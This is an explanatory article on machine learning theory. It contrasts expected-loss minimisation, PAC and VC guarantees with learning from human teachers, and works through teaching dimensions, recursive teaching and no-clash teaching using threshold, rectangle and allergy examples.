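# Learning from human teachers: alternatives to minimising expected loss

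## What does it mean to model learning as minimising expected loss?

Machine learning is the study of programs that use data to get better at a task, without a programmer writing out the rule for it. In its most common form, supervised learning, the data are pairs of an input and the right answer to it, such as a photograph and the word "dog", or a blood test and a diagnosis. The standard mathematical description treats learning as choosing from a set of candidate rules, where the best rule is the one with the smallest average error on cases from some fixed source. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, observe that "good" performance in this tradition invariably means a small average loss on new data.

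### Loss and its averages

Vapnik, one of the model's founders, divides it into three parts in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. A generator draws each input independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A supervisor returns an answer to each input. A learning machine can compute any function in a given set and has to find the one that comes closest to the supervisor's answers.

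The supervisor need not be a person. *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), gives the example of telling electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a detector. A simulator serves as the supervisor by producing readings for each kind of particle, so every reading comes with its true label.

Let z be one case, an input together with its right answer, and let θ be the numbers that specify a model, such as the weights of a neural network. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how bad the model's answer is on that case. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For numerical predictions, such as tomorrow's temperature, statisticians often use the squared loss, so an error of 3 degrees gives a loss of 9 and an error of 1 degree gives a loss of 1.

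The quantity to minimise is the expected loss, also known as the risk:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(Z, θ)]

Here Z is a random case and E is the average over the distribution Z comes from. Under the zero-one loss, L(θ) is the probability that the model gets the next case wrong. Because L(θ) is an average, it doesn't show how errors are spread across cases. An error rate of 1% may mean that the model is occasionally wrong for everyone or always wrong for one person in a hundred.

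Nobody can compute L(θ), because nobody knows the distribution. What the learner has is n training examples Z₁, …, Zₙ, and it can compute the average over those, the empirical loss:

Lₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(Z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(Zₙ, θ)]

A model that mislabels 3 of 200 training photographs has an empirical loss of 0.015. Training is a search for a θ that makes this number small. Neural networks usually do this by gradient descent, in which the computer repeatedly works out which small change to each weight would lower the empirical loss and makes that change. Duarte and colleagues point out that this doesn't work with the zero-one loss, because it does not vary smoothly with the weights. Engineers therefore train on smoother substitutes.

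The learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules or models it chooses from. It might contain all straight lines through a scatter of points, or all settings of the weights in a particular network. Independent sampling, or i.i.d. sampling (for "independent and identically distributed"), means drawing each example separately from the same distribution. The new cases on which the model is judged come from that distribution too.

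### Why a low empirical loss predicts a low expected loss

Suppose first that someone chooses a single model before looking at any data. Its losses on the n examples are then like repeated measurements of one quantity, and their average approaches the expected loss as n grows. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) put the gap between the average and the expected loss at order 1/√n or less for well-behaved losses. About two-thirds of the time, a model with a true error rate of 10% will have a measured error rate between 7% and 13% on 100 examples, and between 9.7% and 10.3% on 10,000.

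Learning is harder than this, because the learner picks its model after seeing the data. If 1,000 models each guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is better than even. That model has an empirical loss of zero but will be wrong half the time on new questions, a failure known as overfitting.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, worked out when a whole class is safe from it. By Bernoulli's theorem, the frequency of one event in a run of independent trials converges to its probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked when the largest gap between frequency and probability across a whole class of events also shrinks to zero. Their answer depends on how many different ways members of the class can divide r points into points inside and points outside. Rays on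 a line (all the points up to some cut-off) can divide r points in only r + 1 ways, since only the cut-off's position among the points matters, while open sets in an interval can divide them in all 2^r ways.

There is no middle ground. The two mathematicians proved that the count either equals 2^r for every r or never exceeds r^d + 1 for some fixed d. In the second case, once n is at least 2/ε², the probability that any member of the class shows a gap larger than ε after n trials is at most

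4 · m(2n) · e^(−ε²n/8)

where m(2n) is the count for 2n points. The exponential factor shrinks faster than any power of n can grow, so the bound goes to zero, and it does so whatever the distribution. Vapnik adds that this uniform convergence is necessary as well as sufficient for the minimiser of empirical loss to approach the best expected loss in the class.

György and colleagues also list arguments for such guarantees that rely on the stability of the training algorithm instead of counting. These arguments are of interest for large neural networks, which can often fit even random labels and yet do well on new cases after ordinary training. With or without such guarantees, engineers check directly by measuring the loss on a test set kept out of training.

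### Probably approximately correct

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, reached a similar guarantee from computer science. This is usually called "probably approximately correct" learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, motivates it with a small child and a picture book. An adult tells the child whether the animal in each picture is a dog, and the child should end up able to recognise dogs in future pictures.

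The guarantee has two parameters, an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A class of rules is learnable if there is an algorithm that, for any ε and δ and given enough examples, outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis that errs on a new case with probability at most ε. The number of examples may depend on ε and δ, but the same algorithm and number must work for every distribution of inputs and every true rule in the class. The error tolerance ("approximately") is necessary because the sample may miss rare cases, and the failure probability ("probably") is necessary because the whole sample may be unrepresentative by bad luck. Valiant also required the algorithm to finish in a feasible number of steps.

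For a finite class of |H| hypotheses the proof takes a few lines. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with all n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

and any learner that outputs a hypothesis consistent with that many examples meets the guarantee. Servedio illustrates it with conjunctions, rules such as "red and not metal" over a list of yes-or-no attributes. Ten attributes allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions, since a rule can demand each attribute, forbid it or ignore it. For 1% error and 95% confidence the formula then gives about 1,400 examples. With twenty attributes there are some 3.5 billion conjunctions, and the number of examples rises only to about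 2,500. The catch is computational: for many richer classes, finding a consistent hypothesis is itself a hard problem.

### A threshold on a line

The formula for finite classes does not apply to thresholds on a line, because there are infinitely many of them, but a direct argument works. Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, imagine a scientist who diagnoses a disease from the level of a protein in the blood. Suppose everyone at or above some unknown level t has the disease and everyone below it does not. (The paper puts the ill patients below the threshold, but the argument is the same in mirror image.) The learner receives a random sample of patients with their diagnoses and places its threshold at the smallest positive example, which is the lowest protein level among the ill patients in the sample.

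This estimate cannot fall below t, so the learner never calls a healthy person ill. Its only errors are ill patients whose levels lie between t and the estimate. Now mark off an interval that starts at t and runs upwards until it holds exactly 1% of the population. If even one training example lands there, the estimate lies in the interval too, and the zone of error holds at most 1% of people. The learner can therefore miss its target only when all n examples miss the interval. Each does so with probability 0.99, and all of them with probability 0.99ⁿ. To bring that down to 0.05 takes

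n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ ln(1/0.05) / 0.01 ≈ 300

random examples. (If fewer than 1% of people have the disease at all, the learner is within its tolerance regardless.) Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% costs only another 160 examples or so, while cutting the error to 0.1% takes 3,000. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) uses the same placement, as the most conservative of the consistent thresholds, and has the same dependence on ε and δ.

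Tassarotti and colleagues checked their version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and found a slip in two standard textbooks. An interval holding exactly 1% may not exist if many patients share the same reading. A more careful definition of the interval repairs the proof.

The final estimate depends on only one of the 300 patients, and a teacher who knew t could locate the threshold with two examples, one close on either side. Even 300 is a small number by the standards of the theory, and it depends on clean labels. The error bound falls roughly as 1/n when some rule in the class fits the data perfectly, and as 1/√n when none does. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, say that bounds of the same order take 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

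### Language models in the same template

The "answer" in a training example can be anything worth predicting, and György and colleagues include the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a language model, a case z is a stretch of text together with the token that came next. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 1.39 if it was 0.25. The empirical loss is the average of these losses over the training text.

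The assumption of independent sampling holds only loosely here, because neighbouring tokens depend on one another and developers choose which text to include. They aim for good coverage, test the model on a growing set of benchmarks, and add data where it does badly.

Developers also train reward models, networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. The data are comparisons: a prompt, two answers A and B, and a human rater's choice between them. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the usual formula turns the difference into a probability:

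P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the model gives A a probability of 0.73, so the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The average over the comparisons is an ordinary empirical loss, with the rater as supervisor. Minimising expected loss describes the next stage less well, when developers train the language model to earn high scores. The loss can be minus the score, but the language model generates the answers it trains on, so the data distribution changes as the model changes.

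### Bayes' rule

Learning can also mean revising degrees of belief. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if h is true. P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the resulting probabilities, the posteriors, add up to 1.

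Return to the blood test, and suppose that levels are whole numbers from 1 to 100, all equally common. There are two hypotheses, equally probable at the start: everyone above 20 is ill, or everyone above 60 is. A clinic picks one ill patient at random, and the level is 70. Under the first hypothesis ill patients occupy 80 levels, so the likelihood is 1/80. Under the second they occupy 40, so it is 1/40. The posterior for the second hypothesis is

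(1/40 · 1/2) / (1/40 · 1/2 + 1/80 · 1/2) = 2/3

and another random ill patient with a level above 60 would raise it to 4/5. The method of selection matters. If the clinic had instead picked someone from the whole population, who turned out to have a level of 70 and the disease, the likelihood would be 1/100 under both hypotheses and the posterior would stay at one half.

Duarte and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no label, the ideal minimiser of the logarithmic loss is the posterior probability of "yes" given the input, as defined by Bayes' rule. The prior is the share of "yes" cases in the training data. Physicists often train on equal numbers of signal and background events, although signal may be very rare in the experiment. If signal makes up 1% of events in the experiment, an output of 0.9 from such a model corresponds to a real probability of about 8%.

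### Where the framework came from

According to *Loss* (Campolo, 2025), the word "loss" entered statistics in 1939, when Abraham Wald used it for the money that an error costs in industrial production. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, and he later described ways to adjust its connections in response to its mistakes. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their convergence results by July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. In 1984 Valiant insisted that the theory should account for the amount of computation as well as the amount of data. Servedio recalls that the idea of a rigorous framework for machine learning was far from mainstream at the time.

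The framework succeeded in large part because users don't need to know the distribution and can move to a new kind of task by changing the loss function. From the mid-1980s, backpropagation made the minimisation practical for networks with several layers by efficiently computing how each weight affects the loss. The framework also gave researchers a common score. Vapnik, for example, reports error rates on handwritten and printed digits from the US mail, with 9,709 training images and 2,007 test images. The error was 5.1% for a network trained to minimise empirical loss, 3.3% for the best refinement, and about 2.5% for people. Public contests on shared test sets became the field's normal way of measuring progress, and Campolo notes that some observers credit them for that progress more than any single invention.

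The founders considered the teacher but kept the role small. Valiant let the learner question an oracle, which might be a human expert, but wanted to avoid "giving the teacher too much power". A teacher free to arrange a sequence of examples could encode the whole program in it. That would be programming, which Valiant's definition of learning excluded. Three decades later, Vapnik and Izmailov wrote that in the classical paradigm "Teacher does not play an important role", and suggested that this might be why machines seem to need so many more examples than human students.

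## What does this model leave out when a teacher supplies the data?

Critics of the standard model make four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others. First, a teacher chooses examples instead of drawing them at random. Second, teachers also give explanations, corrections and comparisons, which are not labelled examples. Third, what a message teaches depends on the learner. Fourth, a teacher may want something other than a low average error.

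### Chosen examples

The claim about chosen examples comes mainly from cognitive science. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) point out that formal models of learning nearly always assume, often implicitly, that some uninformative random process produced the data. Neural network models of the mind, for instance, specify how the weights change but generally not where the examples come from. A teacher, by contrast, picks examples to lead the learner to the right answer, a practice known as pedagogical sampling.

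Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, make this criticism of machine learning. They had 39 people teach text patterns, such as "exactly five digits", by writing strings that did or didn't fit. The teachers tended to write a string that fitted and then edit it slightly into one that didn't, such as 12345 followed by 1234A. Each string depended on the last and the order carried information, so the strings were not independent samples. Zhu (2013), in *Three Assertions about Interactive Machine Learning*, says that teachers who are far from ideal also don't provide independent samples, and thinks machine learners should exploit this.

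For example, suppose a teacher has in mind a rectangle on a 10-by-10 board that covers columns 3 to 7 and rows 2 to 5, which is 20 cells. The teacher marks two opposite corners (column 3, row 2 and column 7, row 5) as "inside". The hypothesis class is all 3,025 rectangles that follow the grid lines.

A rectangle has zero empirical loss if it contains both marked cells. Its left edge can be column 1, 2 or 3, its right edge any column from 7 to 10, its first row 1 or 2, and its last row anything from 5 to 10. That leaves

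3 × 4 × 2 × 6 = 144

rectangles in a tie at zero. One is the teacher's and another is the whole board. If new cells come from all over the board with equal probability, the teacher's rectangle has an expected loss of 0 and the whole board has an expected loss of 0.8, because it wrongly includes 80 cells out of 100. A learner that picked among the 144 at random would have an expected loss of about a third. Minimising empirical loss gives it no reason to do anything better.

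The guarantee for finite classes doesn't help either. It limits the error to at most 10%, with 95% confidence, after about 110 random examples, but this teacher has given only two, and they aren't random. Most readers will still guess that the teacher didn't mean the whole board, because a helpful teacher who did would have marked its corners.

### Why reweighting does not break the tie

Statisticians have a standard repair for training data that come from the wrong distribution. Importance weighting, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) defines it, multiplies the loss on each training input x by

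w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x)

The weight w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x) corrects for the difference between training and use. If an input appears four times as often in training as in use, its loss is multiplied by a quarter. Each input then contributes P_train(x) · w(x) times its loss to the weighted average, which equals P_test(x) times its loss.

The cancellation fails where P_train(x) is zero. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states the condition that every input that can occur at test time must have some chance of occurring in training. A teacher who always marks these two corners gives the other 98 cells no chance of appearing in training. Those cells make up 98% of the test distribution, but they never produce a loss to weight. Changing the weights on the two marked cells doesn't help, because all 144 rectangles have zero loss on both.

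*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to test inputs that lie outside the training data, but it uses validation examples from the uncovered region. Here, someone other than this teacher would have to supply those extra cells. A teacher who very occasionally marked other cells would technically satisfy the condition. But a cell with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in the lesson would get a weight of 100, and weights that large make the result vary widely from one sample to the next. The learner would also need to know the teacher's probabilities, which depend on where the rectangle is.

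### Messages other than labelled examples

Vapnik and Izmailov note that human teachers give explanations, comments, comparisons and metaphors as well as examples. In their alternative to the classical model, the learner receives triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is extra information available only during training. For example, x might be a biopsy image, x* the pathologist's written report, and y whether the biopsy shows cancer.

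Their explanation of why this could help starts from the gap between 320 examples and 100,000. When no rule in the class fits the data perfectly, their learner has to estimate how far each training case falls short of the boundary, which adds one unknown per example. If a teacher could supply those amounts, the learner would regain the faster rate. Real teachers don't know them, but a pathologist's report may make them easier to predict. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026), which extends the idea to large pretrained models, finds a benefit when the teacher comes closer to the truth than the learner could alone, the learner can imitate the teacher quickly, and the teacher's explanations come from a simple enough class.

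*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) models comments on a learner's actions, and other researchers model worked solutions. György and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on small logic puzzles. Such networks tend to fail on puzzles from a different generator when they learn only from the answers, but theirs got 99.9% of those puzzles right after learning from written reasoning steps. The result suggests that explanation helps, though the network learned the steps by predicting the next token, which is ordinary loss minimisation on richer data.

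### The learner's mind

The guarantee for random examples covers any learner whose hypothesis fits all the examples, but a set chosen by a teacher may work only for some learners. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule over d yes-or-no attributes, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples teaches the rule exactly to a maximum-margin learner, which places its boundary as far as possible from the examples. They expect a neural network to do very poorly on the same set.

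*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) builds a general theory on this dependence. It models a mind as a set of starting concepts and rules for which concepts unlock which others. In one example, two learners both start from counting and end at multiplication, but one must learn addition before it can make sense of objects laid out in rows and columns, and the other must learn these in the reverse order. A lesson that opens with rows and columns informs only the second learner. Taşkesen proves that one course for everybody can be slower than personal teaching by a factor proportional to the number of types of learner. The proof concerns idealised minds and leaves open how much real pupils differ.

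### The teacher's aim

Suppose a pupil is being taught to tell whether one number is greater than or equal to another, but learns "greater than" instead. On random pairs of 20-digit binary numbers, the two rules disagree about once in a million. The pupil's expected loss is only about 0.000001, but a teacher would still say that the pupil hasn't learned the rule.

György and colleagues, who use this pair of rules, argue that a learner should answer correctly on every input. They would judge it by its largest loss on any input, which for this pupil is 1. They apply this standard only to tasks such as deduction and arithmetic, where rules determine the correct answer. They accept that no learner can meet it in general on tasks such as image recognition, where only the data define the correct answer.

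### A standard of success

Defenders of the standard model can accept much of this. They can say that expected loss is a standard for judging what a learner ends up with, and need not describe how the learner got there. Similarly, an examiner who picks exam questions at random isn't claiming that the students learned from random questions.

Some of the critics already use expected loss this way. Vapnik and Izmailov keep exactly the classical goal, the lowest probability of error on new cases, and even assume that their triplets come from independent sampling. Zhu describes an ideal teacher as one who picks the set of examples D that minimises

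E[ℓ(f(x | D), y)] + effort(D)

where f(x | D) is the learner's prediction for x after studying D. The expectation is over future cases. Nothing in the lesson itself is random.

This reply answers the claims about chosen examples, other kinds of message and the learner's mind, because they all concern how the learner reaches a hypothesis. It doesn't answer the claim about the teacher's aim, which disputes the standard for judging hypotheses. It also gives up the reason for minimising empirical loss, which was that doing so leads to a low expected loss, because that argument depends on random examples. On the board, the standard ranks the teacher's rectangle above the other 143 but gives the learner no way to find it from two corners.

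The critics can't object to the model just for being idealised, because Shafto and colleagues idealise too. They present their theory as an account of what a rational learner should conclude, and leave open which mental steps people go through. Defenders sometimes make the bolder claim that minimising loss on enough data produces a system that can then take instruction, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

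### Preferences that break ties

No practical learner relies on empirical loss alone. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, cites a theorem that every algorithm does equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible data distributions. Any learner that does better on the distributions we care about does so because of a prior preference. If the board's learner prefers the smallest rectangle that fits, the two corners give it the right answer immediately. The blood-test learner had such a preference when it put its threshold at the lowest positive example.

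How a learner chooses between rules with equal loss can matter a great deal. Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for ERMs*, study learners that minimise empirical loss on a few points picked from a large dataset. If a linear boundary in d dimensions separates the data, d + 1 well-chosen points are always enough for a maximum-margin learner to classify the whole dataset correctly. If the learner may break ties arbitrarily, the guaranteed error in two or more dimensions falls only at a rate of about 1/n, even with the best choice of n points.

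This breaks the tie but doesn't fully answer the claim about chosen examples, because the best preference depends on how the examples were selected. If the two marked cells had been drawn at random from inside the rectangle, the smallest box around them would cover, on average, fewer than 6 of the rectangle's 20 cells. A learner with a fixed preference for the smallest box gives the same answer whether a teacher chose the cells or they were drawn at random. People respond differently in the two cases. Ouyang and Frank cite an experiment with this task in which learners did worse on helpful examples after being told that the examples were random. Making this reply also means accepting the claim about the learner's mind, since a teacher has to know the learner's preference to choose the right points.

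### Online and active learning

Parts of learning theory stopped assuming random sampling long ago. Nick Littlestone's online model has no separate training set. The learner predicts the label of each case as it arrives, then finds out whether it was right. *Resource-bounded Dimension in Computational Learning Theory* (2010) explains that the measure of performance is the number of mistakes the learner makes in the worst case, when an adversary chooses the order of the cases.

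On the board, the learner can predict by majority vote among the rectangles that still fit. Whenever the vote is wrong, the learner discards at least half of those rectangles. The initial 3,025 rectangles can be halved at most 11 times before only one is left, so the learner makes at most 11 mistakes, whatever cells come up and in whatever order. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) derives similar guarantees for many kinds of prediction that hold no matter what outcomes occur.

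An active learner chooses which cases to ask about. For learning a threshold on a line, Zhu gives an error of order 1/n after n random examples and of order 1/2ⁿ after n of the learner's own questions, because each question can halve the remaining interval. Ten questions narrow the threshold to about a thousandth of the range, whereas a teacher needs only two examples.

So the mathematics of learning doesn't require random data, which partly answers the claim about chosen examples. It also bears on two of the other claims. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) studies a setting in which the teacher responds to a mistake with both the right label and an explanatory feature. Ordinary online learning is a special case of this setting. Counting mistakes in the worst case, rather than averaging over a distribution, also comes closer to the teacher's aim.

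These models have no teacher who is trying to help. The limit of 11 mistakes is the same whether a friend or an enemy picks the cells. For active learning, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) notes that a learner choosing its own queries gains at most one bit per round on average, enough to halve the possibilities, and that a teacher who knows the target can exceed this. The two corners cut 3,025 rectangles to 144, which is 4.4 bits from two examples. The other 7.2 bits are available only to a learner that considers why the teacher chose those cells. The teacher's advantage is vulnerable because it relies on a picture of the learner's beliefs that can become inaccurate. This returns to the earlier claim about the learner's mind, which neither online nor active learning addresses.

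### Criteria other than the average

Losses can be summarised by something other than their average. Holland and Tanabe survey many alternatives and suggest asking what a desirable distribution of losses would look like. A hospital, for example, might care most about the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. The criterion that György and colleagues propose is also built from a loss, but takes the maximum over inputs instead of the mean. This reply therefore answers the claim about the teacher's aim but doesn't bear on the other three.

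Even a better criterion than expected loss can't distinguish two rules that have the same loss on every training example. For instance, a sample of 100,000 random pairs of 20-digit binary numbers has about a nine in ten chance of containing no pair of equal numbers. "Greater than" and "greater than or equal to" then have the same average loss and the same maximum loss. A teacher would show the pupil an equal pair, such as 7 and 7, to separate the two rules.

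## How few examples are enough when a teacher chooses them?

A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that only one hypothesis in the class fits. The clues of a well-made sudoku work this way, since only one completed grid fits them all. Learning theorists count the examples in the smallest teaching set to measure how much a learner can gain from a teacher who knows the answer. The count depends heavily on what the teacher may assume about the learner.

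### Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, credit the standard measure to Shinohara and Miyano, who published in 1991, and to Goldman and Kearns, who published in 1995. Each hypothesis h in a class H has a smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension is the size of that set for the hypothesis that is hardest to teach:

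TD(H) = max over h in H of (size of the smallest teaching set for h)

Take the blood test again, with whole-number levels from 1 to 999 and a threshold t anywhere from 1 to 1,000, where 1,000 means that nobody is ill. An active learner, who halves the range with each question, finds t with 10 questions. A teacher who knows that t is 400 shows a healthy patient at 399 and an ill one at 400, and no other threshold fits both. The two extreme thresholds need one example each, so the teaching dimension is 2. (The passive learner needed about 300 random patients, and only to bring its error down to 1%.)

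With a million possible thresholds, the active learner would need 20 questions and the teacher would still need 2 examples. Zhu (2013) explains in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* that the active learner has to search for the boundary, while the teacher already knows where it is.

On the 10-by-10 board, 144 rectangles fit the two marked corners, so the corners alone are not a teaching set. The teacher has to add four cells marked "outside", one against each side of the rectangle. Each one rules out the rectangle that extends one row or column further on that side, and no cell can do this for two sides. The teacher also needs at least two inside cells to rule out smaller rectangles. The smallest teaching set therefore has six examples, and six are enough for any rectangle on the board.

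It can be hard for a teacher to find the fewest examples that together rule out every rival hypothesis. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) cites a proof that computing the teaching dimension is NP-hard, so no fast method is known for large classes in general.

### One hard hypothesis

Because the teaching dimension is a maximum over hypotheses, one hypothesis that is hard to teach can make it large. Suppose a parent is teaching a babysitter which of 50 foods a child is allergic to, and the child is allergic to at most one. There are 51 hypotheses, one for each food and one for no allergy. The parent can teach a peanut allergy with one example, that peanuts cause a reaction. To teach that the child has no allergy, the parent has to say that each of the 50 foods is safe, because the babysitter could still suspect any food left out. The teaching dimension is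 therefore 50 (or n with n foods), although 50 of the 51 hypotheses need only one example.

Taking the minimum over hypotheses instead of the maximum gives 1 here, but a minimum describes only the easiest hypothesis. *Teaching dimension, VC dimension, and critical sets in Latin squares* (2016) gives this as a reason to prefer a measure called the recursive teaching dimension. Zilles and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and it comes from the following procedure:

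1. Find the hypotheses with the smallest teaching sets, record those sets, and remove the hypotheses from the class.
2. Do the same with the hypotheses that remain. They now have fewer rivals, so their teaching sets may be smaller than before.
3. Stop when the class is empty. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest set recorded.

In the allergy example, the first round removes all 50 single-food hypotheses, each with a teaching set of one example. Only "no allergy" is left, and its teaching set is empty because there are no other hypotheses to rule out. The largest teaching set in either round has one example, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1 however many foods there are.

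The saving depends on the teacher and learner agreeing that, when several hypotheses fit the examples, the learner will choose the one that the procedure removed last. Both must therefore know the order of removal. A babysitter who hears of no reactions then concludes that the child has no allergy. If the babysitter hears "peanuts, reaction", only one hypothesis fits.

With the same procedure, a teacher can identify any rectangle on the board using at most two examples, placed at its opposite corners. In the full class, two examples can single out only the whole board. Once the whole board is removed, the four rectangles one row or column smaller need only their own opposite corners, because no larger rectangle remains to be ruled out. The procedure then continues in the same way through the remaining rectangles. The learner's part of the agreement is to choose the smallest rectangle that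 fits the examples.

A learner can also start with such a ranking instead of deriving it from a procedure. In preference-based teaching, the learner outputs the highest-ranked hypothesis that fits the examples, so the teacher has to rule out only those ranked above the target. For a finite class, the best ranking needs exactly as many examples as recursive teaching does, because every order of removal corresponds to a ranking, and vice versa, with the hypotheses removed first ranked lowest.

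These shorter lessons work with fewer kinds of learner. The six-example lesson works with any learner whose hypothesis fits the examples, but the two-example lesson fails with a learner that prefers large rectangles.

### Collusion

A teacher and learner who can agree on a ranking might also agree on a code. Zhu points out that a teacher could convey a threshold with one example placed exactly on it, if the learner knows to take the example's position as the threshold. In the extreme case, the digits of a single number could encode any hypothesis. The number of examples would then not indicate how hard the hypothesis is to learn. Valiant had ruled out this kind of teaching because he considered it programming.

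Goldman and Mathias proposed a test in 1996 that requires a learner to keep the hypothesis it has settled on when it sees further examples that agree with it. The test excludes, for example, a code in which the teacher always shows one ill patient whose level is 300 above the threshold, so that a patient at 700 signals a threshold of 400 and a patient at 701 signals 401. If the learner sees both patients, they agree with either threshold, so it must stay with 400 if it had settled on that, or with 401 if it had settled on that. But when a lesson is an unordered set, the learner has the same data in both cases and cannot give both answers.

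The code fails because each threshold fits the other's lesson. No-clash teaching prevents this by requiring that, for any two hypotheses, at least one of the two lessons cont
ain an example that rules out the other hypothesis. In *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*, Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) credit the idea to Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) and Fallat and colleagues (2023), who proved that it needs the fewest examples of any method that presents the lesson all at once and passes the Goldman–Mathias test.

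The reasoning about 700 and 701 applies to any pair of hypotheses that fit each other's lessons, so every method that passes the test must avoid such clashes. Conversely, if no lessons clash, the learner can look for a hypothesis that fits all the examples and whose whole lesson is among them. Only one hypothesis can meet both conditions, because two would fit each other's lessons and therefore clash. Adding more examples that agree with this hypothesis doesn't change the learner's choice.

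Recursive teaching passes the test, because the lesson for a hypothesis removed early rules out everything still in the class. No-clash teaching can need fewer examples. Suppose a child may be allergic to milk, to nuts, to both or to neither. Any single fact fits two of the four hypotheses, so recursive teaching needs two examples. One is enough with these lessons:

| Hypothesis | Lesson |
|---|---|
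| Neither | Milk, no reaction |
| Nuts only | Nuts, reaction |
| Both | Milk, reaction |
| Milk only | Nuts, no reaction |

"Milk, no reaction" also fits "nuts only", but the lesson for "nuts only" rules out "neither". The other pairs work in the same way. Yet a babysitter who learns only that milk is safe has to conclude that nuts are safe too, which looks very much like a code. Zhu's single example at the threshold also passes the Goldman–Mathias test, provided the learner always puts its threshold at the lowest ill patient it has seen. The test therefore excludes only codes that fail when more data arrive, not every convention that an outsider would call a code.

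### Teaching and the VC dimension

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a hypothesis class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, meaning that the class contains a hypothesis for every possible way of labelling those points. The VC dimension controls how many random examples a learner needs, so a link between it and the number of examples a teacher needs to choose would connect learning from data with learning from a teacher.

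Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes the lower of two patients ill and the higher one healthy. Rectangles on the board have a VC dimension of 4. They can pick out any combination of four cells arranged in a diamond. With five cells, any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must contain the remaining cell too.

| Hypothesis class | Teaching dimension | Recursive teaching dimension | VC dimension |
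|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 thresholds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| At most one allergy among 50 foods | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Rectangles on a 10-by-10 board | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Any combination of milk and nuts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Warmuth's class | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The allergy example shows that the teaching dimension can be arbitrarily larger than the VC dimension. The recursive teaching dimension stays much closer to the VC dimension. Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression*, found that it is no larger for many natural classes, with rare exceptions.

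Manfred Warmuth designed the class in the last row of the table as a simple exception. *The Hierarchy of Saturating Matching Numbers* (Simon and Telle, 2025) lists its ten hypotheses, which are easiest to picture with five points in a ring. Five of the hypotheses each contain two neighbouring points, and the other five each contain two neighbours and the point opposite them. Whichever two points the teacher labels, and whatever the labels are, at least two hypotheses still fit. No hypothesis therefore has a teaching set of two examples, so even the first round of the recursive procedure needs three.

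Three results limit how far the recursive teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension d. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) starts from a halving argument that ignores d. If we repeatedly choose a point on which the remaining hypotheses disagree and keep those that give it the rarer label, each step removes at least half of them, so some hypothesis has a teaching set of at most log₂|H| examples. For the 3,025 rectangles, that limit is 11. The paper replaces the logarithm with a logarithm of a logarithm, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with d. Chen, Cheng and Tang then removed the dependence on the size of the class, and Hu, Wu and colleagues reduced the exponential to a multiple of d² in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (2017).

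The multiple is large. For one family of hypotheses with a VC dimension of at most 4, Bhore and colleagues list 615 examples as the best earlier upper limit for no-clash teaching. The rectangles on the board also have a VC dimension of 4, but two examples are enough to teach them.

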